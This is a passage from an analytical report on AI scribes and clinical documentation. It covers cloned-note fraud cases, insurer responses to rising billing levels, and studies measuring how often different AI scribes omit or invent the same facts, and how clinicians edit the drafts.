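The penalties can be out of proportion to the sums under review. A Medicare contractor reviewed claims from the medical practice Home Visit MD in 2017, 2020 and 2023. In the last review it rejected all 25 claims, finding that some services had no documentation and that notes were "clearly cloned". Across the three reviews, it examined 90 claims and found about $9,700 in overpayments. Medicare revoked the practice's billing privileges and barred it from re-enrolling for ten years, and an HHS judge upheld the revocation in June 2026. The practice argued that the samples were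 a small part of its billing, but the judge said this wrongly assumed the unreviewed claims were sound. Cloning was only one of the contractor's findings, and the judge put more weight on the practice's failure to change after two earlier warnings.

Cloning was more central to a case against Somerset Cardiology Group, a group of six physicians in New Jersey. They paid $422,741 to settle allegations that they had cloned progress notes and billed visits at too high a level. HCCA's *Cloning of Progress Notes, Upcoding Lead To Fraud Settlement* called this possibly the first fraud settlement to result from cloned electronic records.

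### A case from the notes to the settlement

The Justice Department's complaint against Vohra, one of the largest US providers of bedside wound care, describes how software can produce such notes. Vohra's doctors visited nursing homes and removed dead tissue from wounds, a procedure called debridement. Medicare pays more for surgical debridement than for the less intensive kind, which mostly leaves healthy tissue alone. Until April 2023, according to the complaint, Vohra's record system offered doctors a single option, "debridement", and billed every procedure as surgical.

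The doctor chose the tissue type, anaesthetic and instrument from short menus and typed in the wound's depth. The software then allegedly added sentences that read like the doctor's own observations, such as one saying the doctor had used "clean surgical technique". It had no field for how much tissue the doctor had removed, so it filled in the amount as if the doctor had removed all the dead tissue in the wound, although Vohra's training materials taught doctors that they would often leave some behind.

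That assumption affected the bill. For one man's wound, the software recorded the removal of 90 to 108 square centimetres a week. Medicare's basic code covers the first 20, and an add-on code covers each further 20 or part of it, so 90 justified four add-ons and 108 justified five. If the doctor had removed only 20 square centimetres, the bill should have included no add-ons.

Another man's notes had the kind of repetition that auditors look for. They recorded the removal of 0.05 square centimetres of tissue in each of six consecutive weeks, then 0.04 for three weeks and 0.02 for seven. The department compared the amount to a fraction of a grain of sand, which looks like an arithmetic slip, since 0.02 square centimetres is a patch about 1.4 millimetres on each side. On a wound that small, a ruler marked in millimetres could easily give the same reading for weeks. The repetition is suspicious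 mainly because every note also recorded that the doctor removed all the dead tissue, down to healthy bleeding tissue, yet exactly the same amount was there a week later.

Vohra did not photograph wounds, but people outside the company photographed a 96-year-old woman's wound on the days before and after a reported surgical debridement in January 2024. According to the department, the second photograph shows that the surgery had not taken place. The photographs provided an independent check on the notes. Comparing two Vohra doctors' notes would have been much less useful, because the same programmed assumption supplied the amount of tissue in both, and a reader could not tell which sentences came from the doctor.

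Vohra and its owner agreed to pay $45 million, according to the Justice Department's *Vohra Wound Physicians and its Owner Agree to Pay $45M*, published in November 2025. An independent organisation will review the company's claims and its record software for five years. The settlement left the allegations unproven, and no court found the company liable.

Health care lawyer Rachel Rose soon warned in Physicians Practice's *Recent False Claims Act settlement highlights emerging area of risk* (2025) that manipulating the algorithms behind AI applications could lead to the same liability as in the Vohra case. Her prediction is plausible, but the Vohra complaint concerns fixed text and billing rules that people had programmed, not a language model.

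### Do AI notes carry the same risk?

Timothy Powell, a compliance writer, expects auditors to recognise AI notes as easily as pasted ones. In RACmonitor's *Why AI-Generated Notes Pose the Same Risks as Chart Cloning*, he lists the signs as stock phrases, excessive completeness, contradictions, an unfamiliar voice and traces in system logs. He cites no case in which a payer denied a claim because AI had written the note.

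Most of these signs help an auditor guess what drafted the note, not whether the visit happened as described. The exception is contradictions, which count against a note whoever wrote it. Stock phrases are weaker evidence against an AI scribe's note than against a pasted one, because the content of a properly working scribe's notes depends on what the doctor and patient said, even if the phrasing never changes, while a pasted paragraph doesn't depend on the visit at all.

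But a language model can also draft from old notes, and then the usual test for copying may find nothing. Suppose a nurse practitioner writes this in March:

> Left heel ulcer measures two centimetres, edges clean, no odour or drainage, surrounding skin intact.

In April she is in a hurry, does not look at the heel, and asks a language model to write a new note from the old one:

> The ulcer on the left heel is 2 cm across. Its margins are clean, it does not smell or drain, and the skin around it is unbroken.

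The longest run of words that the March and April notes share is "left heel", so there is no match under the ten-word window that researchers used to measure duplication in hospital records, or even under a three-word window. Yet every finding in the April note comes from March. If the ulcer has grown to three centimetres, the April note is wrong, but an auditor looking for repeated text would have no reason to question it.

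The same test can also raise a false alarm. Two patients see different doctors at a clinic where everyone uses the same AI scribe. Both doctors ask about the same symptoms, both patients have none of them, and the scribe drafts two accurate notes:

> The patient reports no chest pain, shortness of breath, palpitations or leg swelling since the last visit. Blood pressure today is 128 over 76.

> The patient reports no chest pain, shortness of breath, palpitations or leg swelling since the last visit. Blood pressure today is 151 over 94.

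The first 21 of the 24 words match, so running the ten-word window across the two patients' notes marks 88 percent of the second note as duplicate. The three remaining words include the numbers that distinguish a normal blood pressure from a high one. An auditor who queried every note with more than half its text duplicated would query this note but pass the stale one about the ulcer.

Rewording also makes new text less reassuring to auditors. With the earlier figures, doctors who examined the knee wrote a new paragraph 90 percent of the time and those who skipped the examination wrote one only 10 percent of the time, so new wording raised the auditor's confidence that the knee was examined from 95 percent to more than 99. If a model rewrites the old paragraph for doctors who skip the examination, they too may have new wording 90 percent of the time. New wording would then leave the auditor's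 confidence at 95 percent, because it would be equally likely whether or not the doctor examined the knee.

Software that compared meaning instead of words would flag the ulcer notes, but it would also flag notes about a patient whose ulcer really had stayed the same. The auditor would still need a photograph, another nurse's measurement or a recording of the visit. However, the US Government Accountability Office's *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026) warns that some AI tools may not store recordings and transcripts, which limits how far health care providers can check the notes independently.

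Powell is right that AI notes, like cloned ones, can support a bill without describing the visit. But auditors will probably find this problem harder to detect in AI notes than in cloned ones, though he expects them to find it as easily.

### What payers have done about AI-written notes

The clearest change in practice is to billing levels rather than the wording of notes. Digital Health Insights, drawing on a policy brief in the journal *npj Digital Medicine*, reports that on October 1, 2025, the insurer Cigna began automatically reducing many mid- and high-level visit claims by one level unless the documentation clearly supports the higher code. It reports that Aetna Better Health applies similar reviews. Neither insurer has to detect AI to do this, since the result should depend on how well the note supports the code, whether a doctor typed it or an AI scribe drafted it.

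Insurers are also analysing claims data. ACDIS's *AI scribes indicate a shift in coding intensity and reimbursement* quotes a statement from the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which says that it and its member companies are using data to identify inflated billing and set clear expectations for hospitals that use AI. Some doctors believe that automation has gone further. In the opinion piece *AI medical notes are losing the patient story*, Vance (2026), a dermatologist, describes AI systems that search AI-written notes for gaps and trigger denials, but he gives no evidence of how often this happens.

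The share of clinicians using AI for notes or billing codes rose from 21 to 28 percent between 2024 and 2026, according to an American Medical Association survey that GAO cites. GAO has so far mostly raised questions about these tools. In a July 2026 paper, it noted that few independent studies have tested them and that their overall effect on health spending is uncertain, and it asked what information policymakers would need to oversee them.

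### Whether AI notes raise bills

Visits have moved to higher billing levels at health systems that use AI scribes. At six large systems studied by the research company Trilliant Health, the share of new-patient visits at the two highest levels rose by 12 to 20 percentage points from 2018 to 2024, according to HLTH (2026). But much of that period came before AI scribes were common, and levels were rising elsewhere too. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* cites an earlier company finding that one high-level code for emergency visits rose from 32.5 to 39.6 percent of visits between 2018 and 2023.

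Figures from individual health systems are closer to a before-and-after comparison. Digital Health Insights reports that clinicians at Riverside Health in Virginia recorded 14 percent more of the diagnoses that insurers use to adjust payments when they used an AI scribe, and that the average visit at Texas Oncology went from 3.0 documented diagnoses to 4.1. Doctors may previously have left out conditions they discussed. Healthcare Brew gives the example of a patient's history of chronic lung disease, which a doctor may discuss but forget to write down. In that case the higher bill is correct. Trilliant Health accepts this possibility and adds that some doctors may have billed too low for fear of the False Claims Act. Counting diagnoses cannot distinguish these doctors from those whose software exaggerates, so somebody has to compare the notes with what happened at the visits.

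A Blue Cross Blue Shield analysis compared maternity patients' diagnoses with their treatment. Hospitals billed for a diagnosis that can call for a blood transfusion, but many of the patients received neither a transfusion nor any other appropriate treatment. The mismatch added about $22 million in spending in 2023 and 2024, according to TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement*. This is better evidence than a rise in billing levels because the treatment record is at least partly separate from the diagnosis. Still, some patients may have had a mild form that needed no treatment.

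The same research linked much larger sums to coding practices. According to Open Minds' *BCBS Analysis Finds AI-Driven Coding Linked To $663 Million*, it linked $663 million of inpatient spending to AI coding tools, which read notes and choose billing codes, and at least $1.67 billion of outpatient spending to more aggressive coding. These links do not establish a cause. Neither Blue Cross Blue Shield nor Trilliant Health claims that AI caused the increases, and hospital stays billed at the highest severity had already risen by almost 20 percent between 2014 and 2019, according to HCC Buddy's *Coding intensity is climbing where AI documentation landed*.

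The American Hospital Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Coding Intensity* (2026) calls the accusation unsubstantiated and attributes part of the growth to older and sicker patients. Both sides have money at stake, and the association's explanation fits hospital stays better than the rise in diagnoses per visit at a single clinic. In April 2026, Axios reported that insurers and providers in one working group agreed that billing levels had risen, particularly in 2025 as AI scribes spread, but that good data for that year did not yet exist.

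## AI scribes writing up the same visit

To find out how often two notes contain the same error, a researcher needs two notes about the same event and a reliable account of what happened. Hospital charts and insurance claims seldom provide both, but tests of AI scribes can, because the researchers stage the visits. They record actors playing doctor and patient, play the recording to several products, and compare each note with the recording.

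### From the room to the signed note

*From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026) explains that a scribe makes a note in stages, each working only from the output of the one before. A microphone, usually in a phone or laptop, picks up the sound, and the device measures it thousands of times a second to turn it into numbers. Speech-recognition software then matches those numbers to words. When several sequences of words fit, as can happen especially when people interrupt each other or use medical terms, the software chooses the most probable one based on its training. It may also label each stretch of speech as the doctor's, the patient's or a relative's. A wrong label can change the meaning even if every word is correct, for instance by turning a doctor's question about chest pain into a patient's complaint of it.

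A language model then receives the transcript and instructions about the note's format, and writes the draft. It has to leave out most of the conversation. According to Kuhn, the draft may drop a finding, report a symptom the patient denied, sound more certain than the doctor did, or add details that nobody mentioned because they fit a familiar clinical picture. Finally, the clinician reads the draft, corrects any errors they notice, and signs it.

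An error can spread to other notes from any of these stages, but not to the same notes.

| Stage | Example of an error | Notes likely to share it |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | The doctor feels a lump and does not mention it aloud | Notes by any scribe that heard the visit |
| Transcript | The software mistakes one drug's name for another's | Notes from products with the same speech recognition, whenever someone says that name |
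| Draft | The model writes "denies chest pain" although the patient never answered | Notes from products with the same language model or similar instructions |
| Signature | The clinician overlooks the mistake | Usually only that note, though a plausible mistake can get past many clinicians |

Most errors in AI scribes' notes seem to arise in drafting rather than transcription. Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, played 14 simulated visits to five products. Four supplied full transcripts, which averaged 13.9 errors that could have affected the note. About a fifth of these errors, or roughly three per visit, did affect it. The average note had about sixteen errors, so the model probably introduced most of them while selecting and condensing what was said.

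A model can also correct transcript errors when it writes the note. Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues (2025) tested six scribes in *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* and found that some produced excellent notes from slightly faulty transcripts, while others produced worse notes from good transcripts. These corrections help the next reader, but they are guesses from context, and two copies of the same model will tend to produce similar ones.

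### What the audio leaves out

Some information from a visit never reaches any AI scribe. If a patient points to her shoulder and says "it hurts here", the transcript records that she has pain but not where. *Beyond human ears* gives the example of visible distress, which a human scribe in the room might notice. A University of Edinburgh review of 27 articles adds facial expressions, movement and silence, which can be a sign of hesitation, according to Medical Economics' *AI scribes fail to note patient experiences, U.K. review finds* (2026). Speech recognition also tends to lose sounds such as "mm-hm", which may be a patient's whole answer to a question about allergies.

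The physical examination is the largest gap, because a doctor can examine an abdomen thoroughly without saying anything, leaving the scribe with nothing to write. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, told Medical Economics that doctors have to narrate the examination, "which is a little weird if you have never done that before". Even then, if two scribes both record that the abdomen was soft, their agreement confirms only that the doctor said so.

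A doctor who types her own note can draw on what she saw and thought. Foo, Tan and colleagues (2026) found this by accident in *A comparative analysis of AI scribes versus human documentation*. They asked three experienced general practitioners to watch videos of simulated consultations and rate five notes on each, without telling them that a doctor had typed one of the five. The raters marked the doctors' notes down for "hallucination", defined as content that nobody could verify from the transcript. One doctor had recorded a high body mass index when only weight had come up in the conversation. Another had listed a liver function test after telling the patient only that they would get some blood tests done.

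Some of those entries may have been mistakes, and an insurer might well object to them. But they came from a source that none of the scribes had, which is what makes a second record useful. If the doctor instead signs a scribe's draft without adding anything, her note contains the same evidence as the scribe's.

### Whether the notes read alike

Arihisa, Nishiyama and colleagues compared wording directly in *Comparative Analysis of Japanese Clinical Note Styles* (2026). They gave 35 psychiatrists and 24 internists written descriptions of two invented patients, one with depression and one with schizophrenia, and asked them to write a first consultation note for each. Four language models wrote notes from the same descriptions and instructions, once in the role of a psychiatrist and once in that of an internist. All the notes were in Japanese.

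One way to measure similarity is to count the words an editor would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one note into another. The table gives the average number of these edits per word of the note being changed.

| Notes compared | Inserted | Deleted | Replaced | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two psychiatrists' | 2.41 | 0.13 | 0.71 | 3.25 |
| Two internists' | 2.20 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 3.06 |
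| A psychiatrist's and an internist's | 3.89 | 0.12 | 0.70 | 4.71 |
| Two models' as psychiatrists | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 1.30 |
| Two models' as internists | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 1.05 |
| Two models', one in each role | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 1.09 |

The models' notes look far more alike than the physicians', but most of the difference is in the insertions, which mainly reflect length. Some physicians wrote a few phrases and others several paragraphs, whereas the models all wrote at length. The words that the editor keeps, which both notes share in the same order, make up 16 percent of the note for two psychiatrists, 14 percent for two internists and 12 percent for two models in either role. This comparison somewhat inflates the physicians' figures, because words in a short note can easily match words in a long one by chance. Still, it gives no sign that the models reused one another's exact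 wording more than the physicians did. Two standard measures of shared phrases also did not clearly separate the models' notes from the physicians'.

The results for vocabulary are similarly mixed. Arihisa and colleagues calculated the entropy of the terms each group used for a depressive state, a measure that rises when a group uses more terms and uses them more evenly. It was 3.21 bits for psychiatrists, 2.65 for models writing as psychiatrists, 2.32 for models writing as internists and 2.00 for internists, equivalent to about nine, six, five and four equally common terms. The models were less varied than psychiatrists but more varied than internists. Part of the gap with the psychiatrists may come from sample size, since a large group has more chances to use a rare term. When Arihisa and colleagues repeatedly drew small samples of physicians' notes, the models' variety fell largely within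 the physicians' range, but their repetition of word pairs within a note remained unusual.

The clearest loss in the models' notes was the difference between specialties. A psychiatrist's note differed more from an internist's than from another psychiatrist's, but the models wrote much the same note in both roles. A reader could often have guessed a physician's specialty from the note, but would have had to rely on the signature to tell which role a model was filling.

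These figures rest on very few model notes. Physicians wrote 118 of the study's 134 notes, which leaves 16 for the models. That fits four models each writing one note per role and case, with two roles and two cases, though one passage in the paper counts only eight. With one draft per role and case, the study cannot show how much a model's notes vary from one attempt to the next. GPT-4o, one of the models, had also helped draft the case descriptions, and the physicians knew that a language model was involved. Most importantly for an auditor, nobody checked the notes for errors. Text similarity among four different models also can't show how closely a hospital's notes would resemble one another if a single model drafted them all.

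### People and scribes on the same recording

A larger comparison, by Ashok Reddy and colleagues at the Veterans Health Administration, measured quality instead of wording. According to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), they gave recordings of five standardised primary care visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians, including physicians, pharmacists and nurses. Thirty raters scored the notes on a 50-point scale without knowing who or what had written each one. NEJM Clinician adds that each visit had three human notes and that some recordings were deliberately difficult. Two had speakers with accents, one was noisy, and in one both people wore masks.

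The human notes scored higher for all five visits. The gap was especially large for a patient with acute low back pain, for whom the human notes averaged 43.8 points and the AI notes 20.3, according to The Hospitalist.

Foo and colleagues got the opposite ranking. In their four consultations, the doctors' notes averaged 38 out of 50 and the four scribes' notes between 40 and 45, although the overall difference could have been due to chance. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, a study of real outpatient appointments, also found that AI notes scored slightly higher overall in 18 pairs, but slightly lower on accuracy.

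Differences in the studies' set-ups probably explain part of the disagreement. The Veterans clinicians wrote from recordings, as the scribes did, while the Australian doctors had to fit typing their notes around a consultation they were conducting. The scores also depend on the rater. One of Foo's three raters gave the doctors' notes an average score of 27, and another gave the same notes an average of 46.

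An overseer who compares notes most needs to know whether they omit the same findings, which even a perfectly reliable quality score doesn't measure. Two notes may both score 20 because they omit the same ten findings, so a reader can't use either one to find what the other lacks. A reader with two notes that omit different findings can recover nearly everything, even if both notes score 20.

### What kinds of mistakes scribes make

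Most of the mistakes are omissions. They made up 76 percent of errors in Anderson's test of five products and 84 percent in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* (Draper, Cox and colleagues, 2025), which tested seven. *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, 2025) compared two products on scripts based on 11 real visits and found nearly equal totals, 66 errors and 61. Omissions made up 83 percent of errors for one product and 54 percent for the other, which more often included irrelevant or misplaced text.

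Doctors in Draper's study rated 5.3 percent of omissions as very serious, compared with 18.8 percent of hallucinations (content with no basis in the recording). But omissions were so common that they still accounted for 60 percent of the very serious errors. They are also hard to catch, because a clinician has to remember what the note left out, whereas she can recognise a false statement when she reads it.

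Two scribes can make the same type of error without making the same errors, so these figures don't show that different scribes offer no protection against one another. Suppose a patient mentions ten facts, one scribe leaves out the first two, and another leaves out the last two. All their errors are omissions, but they have no error in common. Scribes can also make different types of error about the same fact, as when one omits a dose and the other records it incorrectly.

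Draper and colleagues do report some overlap. More than half of the seven products left out the same kinds of detail, such as stress at work or a patient's fear of cancer. Four products also added a diagnosis that the clinician had not given. Each did so in one of eight visits, and for all four it was the visit about prostate symptoms. The added diagnosis was typically benign enlargement of the prostate. If these errors had fallen on visits at random, the chance of all four falling on the same visit would be 1 in 512.

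The products could have produced this result without copying from one another, since an enlarged prostate is a common explanation for such symptoms. But an auditor who found the diagnosis in four notes might reasonably take it for the clinician's conclusion. As with false values in databases, a shared invention is better evidence of a common cause than a shared omission, because two scribes can easily leave out the same thing by coincidence.

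### Testing whether products miss the same facts

The right test starts with a list of facts and marks each product right or wrong on each one. If one product gets a of N facts wrong and another gets b wrong, and their errors are independent, the expected number that both get wrong is

N × (a/N) × (b/N) = ab/N.

A larger overlap means that the errors are correlated. With more than two products, one multiplies all their error rates in the same way.

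Anderson and colleagues scored the notes in their study against lists of key facts, so the test can be done for five products. On average, the products got 16.7, 23.2, 22.1, 23.3 and 46.1 percent of the facts wrong, counting omissions as wrong. The researchers also reported how often all five were right and how often none was.

| Result | Expected if errors are independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
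| All five right | 20.6% | 35.8% |
| All five wrong | 0.09% | 4.3% |

All five AI scribes were wrong about the same fact almost fifty times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. For about four facts in every hundred, a reader with all five notes would still lack the right information.

The average error rate and the two unanimous results imply that the average correlation between two products was between about 0.15 and 0.42, though the published percentages do not give it directly. Five notes on one visit therefore provided as much evidence as two to three independent notes.

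Part of this correlation must come from some facts being harder than others. Imagine 100 facts, 50 easy and 50 hard. Two products never miss an easy fact, and each misses 40 percent of the hard ones, independently of the other. Each product's overall error rate is 20 percent, so the formula gives 4 shared errors, but the real number will be about 8 (50 × 0.4 × 0.4).

A few facts that no product could get right would not fully explain Anderson's results. If 4.3 percent of the facts were of this kind and the rest were equally hard, all five products would get a fact right about 25 percent of the time, well below the observed 35.8 percent. The remaining facts must also have varied in difficulty, or the products must have shared strengths.

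In an earlier experiment with the same simulated visits, *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings*, Kernberg, Gold and Mohan (2024) used one model for every note. They gave it a professional transcript of each visit and asked for a note three times. For 53 percent of the facts, all three notes were right. For nearly 30 percent, one or two were right, and for the remaining 17 percent or so, all three were wrong. The average error rate was therefore between 27 and 37 percent, depending on how many facts in the middle group were right in one note and how many in two. If errors at those rates had been independent, all three notes would have been wrong about only 2 to 5 percent of the facts. The correlation between two notes was roughly 0.5 to 0.6, so the three gave about as much information as one and a half independent notes.

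Kernberg and colleagues emphasise instead that the model did not make the same errors every time. Its errors varied enough that a second draft would have revealed some of them, but they coincided much more often than expected by chance.

### Two scribes and an interpreter's mistakes

Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) tracked individual errors in a small study, *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*. They scripted five visits with a Spanish-speaking patient or parent, an English-speaking clinician and an interpreter, and planted 20 mistakes in the interpreter's lines. Ten were in the English translations of the patient's words and ten in the Spanish translations of the clinician's. Two AI scribes then produced notes from recordings of the visits. In one visit, a patient complained that his throat itched, the interpreter changed this to burning, and both notes recorded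 a burning throat.

Vendor A's scribe repeated 11 of the 20 mistakes and vendor B's repeated 12. If they had repeated mistakes independently, we would expect them to share 11 × 12/20 = 6.6 on average. The paper does not report how many they shared, but its figures allow only two values.

Vendor B repeated all ten mistakes in the patient's speech, including the eight that vendor A repeated. In the clinician's speech, vendor A repeated three and vendor B two. In one published example, the clinician asked about black stools or bright red blood, the interpreter mentioned only the blood, and the patient answered no. Both vendors repeated the mistake by recording that the patient had denied black stools. Vendor A also left out a ten-day limit on a steroid cream, which vendor B kept. Each vendor therefore repeated one more mistake among the six that the examples do not cover. It may or may not be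 the same one, so the total overlap is 9 or 10.

| Whose speech the interpreter changed | Mistakes | Vendor A repeated | Vendor B repeated | Expected overlap | Actual overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's | 10 | 8 | 10 | 8.0 | 8 |
| Clinician's | 10 | 3 | 2 | 0.6 | 1 or 2 |
| Both, added together | 20 | 11 | 12 | 8.6 | 9 or 10 |
| Both, pooled | 20 | 11 | 12 | 6.6 | 9 or 10 |

The overlap is large compared with the pooled prediction. If the two vendors' errors had fallen at random among the 20 mistakes, they would have shared nine or more only about 4 percent of the time. The correlation is 0.49 with nine shared errors and 0.70 with ten, so the two notes are equivalent to about 1.3 or 1.2 independent records, respectively.

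Separating the speakers removes most of the excess overlap. Both scribes did much worse on the patient's speech, which alone raises the expected overlap from 6.6 to 8.6. The patient's half of the data can't show any further dependence, because vendor B repeated every mistake there, so the overlap had to equal the eight that vendor A repeated. Only the clinician's half is informative, and it contains only ten mistakes. If vendor A repeated three of those at random and vendor B repeated two, they would share at least one 53 percent of the time and both of vendor B's about 7 percent of the time.

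The numbers also depend on what counts as repeating a mistake. Rabotin and colleagues counted the black stools as a repeated mistake because the interpreter's omission led to a denial that the patient never made. Under a stricter rule that excludes such cases, vendor A repeated 9 mistakes and vendor B 11. The pooled prediction falls to about 5, the prediction by speaker to 7.2, and the actual overlap to 7 or 8, so the pattern stays the same.

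An interpreter's mistake shows a limit of the scoring. A clinician told the patient to take Tylenol every six hours, but the interpreter said every four. Both scribes wrote six hours, which was accurate about the clinician's instruction. But the patient had heard four, and an auditor who saw two matching notes would have no reason to suspect a mistake.

### Shared difficulty or shared design

Scribes may fail on the same passage because it would be hard for anyone, or because their designs are similar. Draper and colleagues suggest that difficulty was a reason for the high error scores in their sleep apnoea and rash visits, where speakers hesitated, contradicted themselves or left the diagnosis open. Scribes with similar designs could have the same language model, similar training data or similar instructions about what belongs in a note.

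The interpreter study cannot separate these explanations, even after the split by speaker, because the patients always spoke Spanish and the clinicians always spoke English. If both products handle English better because of their training, the split counts that shared design feature as a difference in difficulty. Rabotin and colleagues consider English-heavy training a plausible cause, though not a complete one. The interpreter left out a child's wheezing and the yellow crust on a rash, but vendor A's note included both from the original Spanish, so the information was in the recording and vendor B's scribe missed it.

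Scribes from different vendors may still share a design. According to Medical Economics, the Edinburgh review notes that many scribes run on language models from large US technology companies. Vendor B's scribe used OpenAI's GPT-4o. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* describes a scribe that Singapore General Hospital built for itself, which also used GPT-4o. A hospital that used both scribes would have the same model drafting both sets of notes.

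Comparing the two experiments on the same 14 visits gives the best available hint that design matters. Repeated drafts from one model had a correlation of about 0.5 to 0.6, compared with 0.15 to 0.42 for notes from five different products. Both experiments also used the same lists of facts, so difficulty alone does not easily explain the gap. The comparison is rough because Kernberg's model worked from clean transcripts and Anderson's products from audio. Kernberg and colleagues also requested all three notes in one conversation, so the model could have reused its first draft in the second and third.

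Human notes on the same recordings would help settle the question, because they provide a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on any model. If clinicians also miss a fact, it is probably hard to hear or easy to overlook, whereas if they catch it and nearly all the AI scribes miss it, that suggests a cause the scribes share. The Veterans study has the necessary notes, 11 by scribes and three by people for each visit, but someone would have to score them fact by fact.

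An auditor comparing two notes can't detect an error that appears in both, whatever caused it. The cause does matter to a hospital deciding whether to give its doctors and nurses different scribes. Using different scribes would reduce errors that come from a shared model, but it wouldn't prevent errors caused by a mumbled sentence or an examination that the doctor never described.

Hospitals also tend to use one scribe for several conversations, whereas most of these experiments used several scribes for one conversation. If a doctor and a physiotherapist see the same patient separately, a mumbled sentence in one visit affects only that visit's note, but a tendency of the drafting model can affect both notes. Biro's test came closest to this, because two residents read each script to each product. But it counted errors by type and did not report how often the second reading produced the same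 errors as the first.

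## What clinicians change in AI drafts

Most tests that use staged visits evaluate only the AI draft. In practice, a clinician who was in the room then edits and signs it. The clinician may remember a swollen knee that nobody mentioned aloud, or know that the patient's dose is 15 mg, not 50. If clinicians correct drafts from what they saw or knew, two notes drafted by the same model can become fairly independent.

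### What a signature adds

Return to the auditor who thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a nurse gave a dose. A draft that shows the dose as given has a likelihood ratio of 9, which raises the auditor's estimate to 50 percent. The nurse then signs the note with that line unchanged. Suppose she would remove a false statement with probability d and would always keep a true one. A true line then survives with probability 1 and a false line with probability 1 − d, so her signature has a likelihood ratio of

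1 / (1 − d).

If she checks nothing, d is 0, the ratio is 1 and the auditor's belief stays at 50 percent. If she catches half of all false statements, the ratio is 2 and the belief rises to 67 percent. If she catches nine in ten, the belief rises to 91 percent.

Review also makes shared errors rarer. In the table, a model makes the same mistake in two clinicians' drafts 10 percent of the time, and each clinician's chance of catching it does not depend on the other's.

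| Share of mistakes each clinician catches | Each signed note wrong | Both wrong | Correlation | Effective number of records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Half | 5% | 2.5% | 0.47 | 1.4 |
| Nine in ten | 1% | 0.1% | 0.09 | 1.8 |

These figures are too favourable if some mistakes are harder to notice than others, because the second clinician is then more likely to miss a mistake that the first one missed.

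An auditor can't determine d from a signed note. But some record systems keep the draft alongside the final text, and the difference between the two is the closest available measure of the clinician's review.

### Cuts, swaps and discarded sections

*Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (Cho, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares drafts with final text at UC Irvine Health in California, where 241 clinicians used the scribe Abridge between December 2023 and April 2025. The researchers joined all text with the same note number and section label, which gave 71,173 pairs, each showing one section of a note before and after editing.

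To estimate how often clinicians replaced everyday words with medical ones, the researchers used a program with a dictionary of 71,386 matched terms. It counted a swap if, for example, "high blood pressure" appeared only in the draft and "hypertension" only in the final section. It found 7,576 swaps, in 5.8 percent of the sections. Some of the most frequent, such as "therapy" to "treatment" and "medication" to "drug", hardly make a note more clinical. A clinician can make any of these changes without remembering the visit, so they add no evidence about the patient.

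Clinicians deleted far more terms than they replaced. Their edits reduced everyday terms by 28.1 percent and clinical terms by 29.1 percent, so everyday terms stayed at about 46 percent of the total. The vocabulary as a whole did not become more clinical, despite the paper's title.

Some of the missing text probably comes from sections that clinicians never used, since they could choose which drafted sections to put in the note. In *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied pairs from the same health system and much the same period, and excluded 32,034 of 98,331 because the final text was empty. In the remaining pairs, sections averaged 205.4 words before editing and 209.5 after. Cho and colleagues mention no such exclusion, and their data include more than twice as many test-result sections as remained in the other study. Discarded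 drafts can't put mistakes in the record, but they also don't show how carefully clinicians check the drafts they keep.

Clinicians differed widely in how much they edited. Cho and colleagues sorted the 207 who had enough notes into three groups. On average, the 175 in the largest group cut 16.5 everyday terms, and the 28 heavy editors cut 133. The other four made no measurable change in any section. The boundaries between groups are partly arbitrary because the researchers fixed the number of groups in advance. A count of dictionary terms also doesn't capture changes such as a corrected dose, so even the four may have checked their drafts.

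Differences between specialties were smaller. Clinicians in surgical specialties cut a median of 13 everyday terms, compared with 10 in primary care and 7 in medical specialties, and chance could explain the gaps (p = 0.083). How much a draft changes seems to depend more on the individual clinician than on the specialty, so an auditor should not assume that two signers gave their drafts the same attention.

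### Adding doubt

A drafting model can state a doctor's guess as fact. One UC Irvine clinician said a note has to describe a patient's neuropathy as "likely due to" diabetes, because there are always other possibilities. If a model tends to drop the "likely", it can make the same mistake in every clinic that uses it.

*Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared 62,811 pairs of draft and final sections. A program matched each draft sentence to the most similar final sentence and counted the pair as rewritten if the two were similar but not nearly identical. In these rewritten passages, clinicians added hedges such as "likely" or "may" to 4,803 sections that had none and removed every hedge from 3,135. The total number of hedges rose from 6,990 to 10,381.

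Most of that rise in hedges comes from the text getting longer. The average section grew from 3.8 words to 5.45 when rewritten, while hedges per hundred words rose only from about 2.9 to 3.0. The list of hedges also includes "or" and "if", which turn up in longer text whether or not the writer is unsure.

The researchers also scored the direction of each change. Clinicians made the text less certain in 3,440 sections and more certain in 2,516. But 386 of the 536 terms on the list signal uncertainty and only 46 signal certainty, so adding almost any kind of text tends to shift the score toward uncertainty. Direct replacements are better evidence. Clinicians changed "likely" to "possibly" 71 times and to "possible" 20 times, and neither reverse change was among the ten most common. Clinicians probably added doubt to the sentences they rewrote, though less than the totals suggest. The main comparison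 leaves out the 216,199 sentences they deleted and the 165,939 they inserted, so the notes as a whole could have become either more or less certain.

Clinicians' edits made drafts from both vendors less certain on average, by 0.34 on the study's scale for Vendor B and 0.20 for Vendor A. Vendor B's drafts may have been more overconfident. Its users may also have worked in different specialties, which the analysis did not adjust for. Dermatologists made their notes less certain by 0.49, while endocrinologists made theirs more certain by 0.26.

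### Edits that bring in new facts

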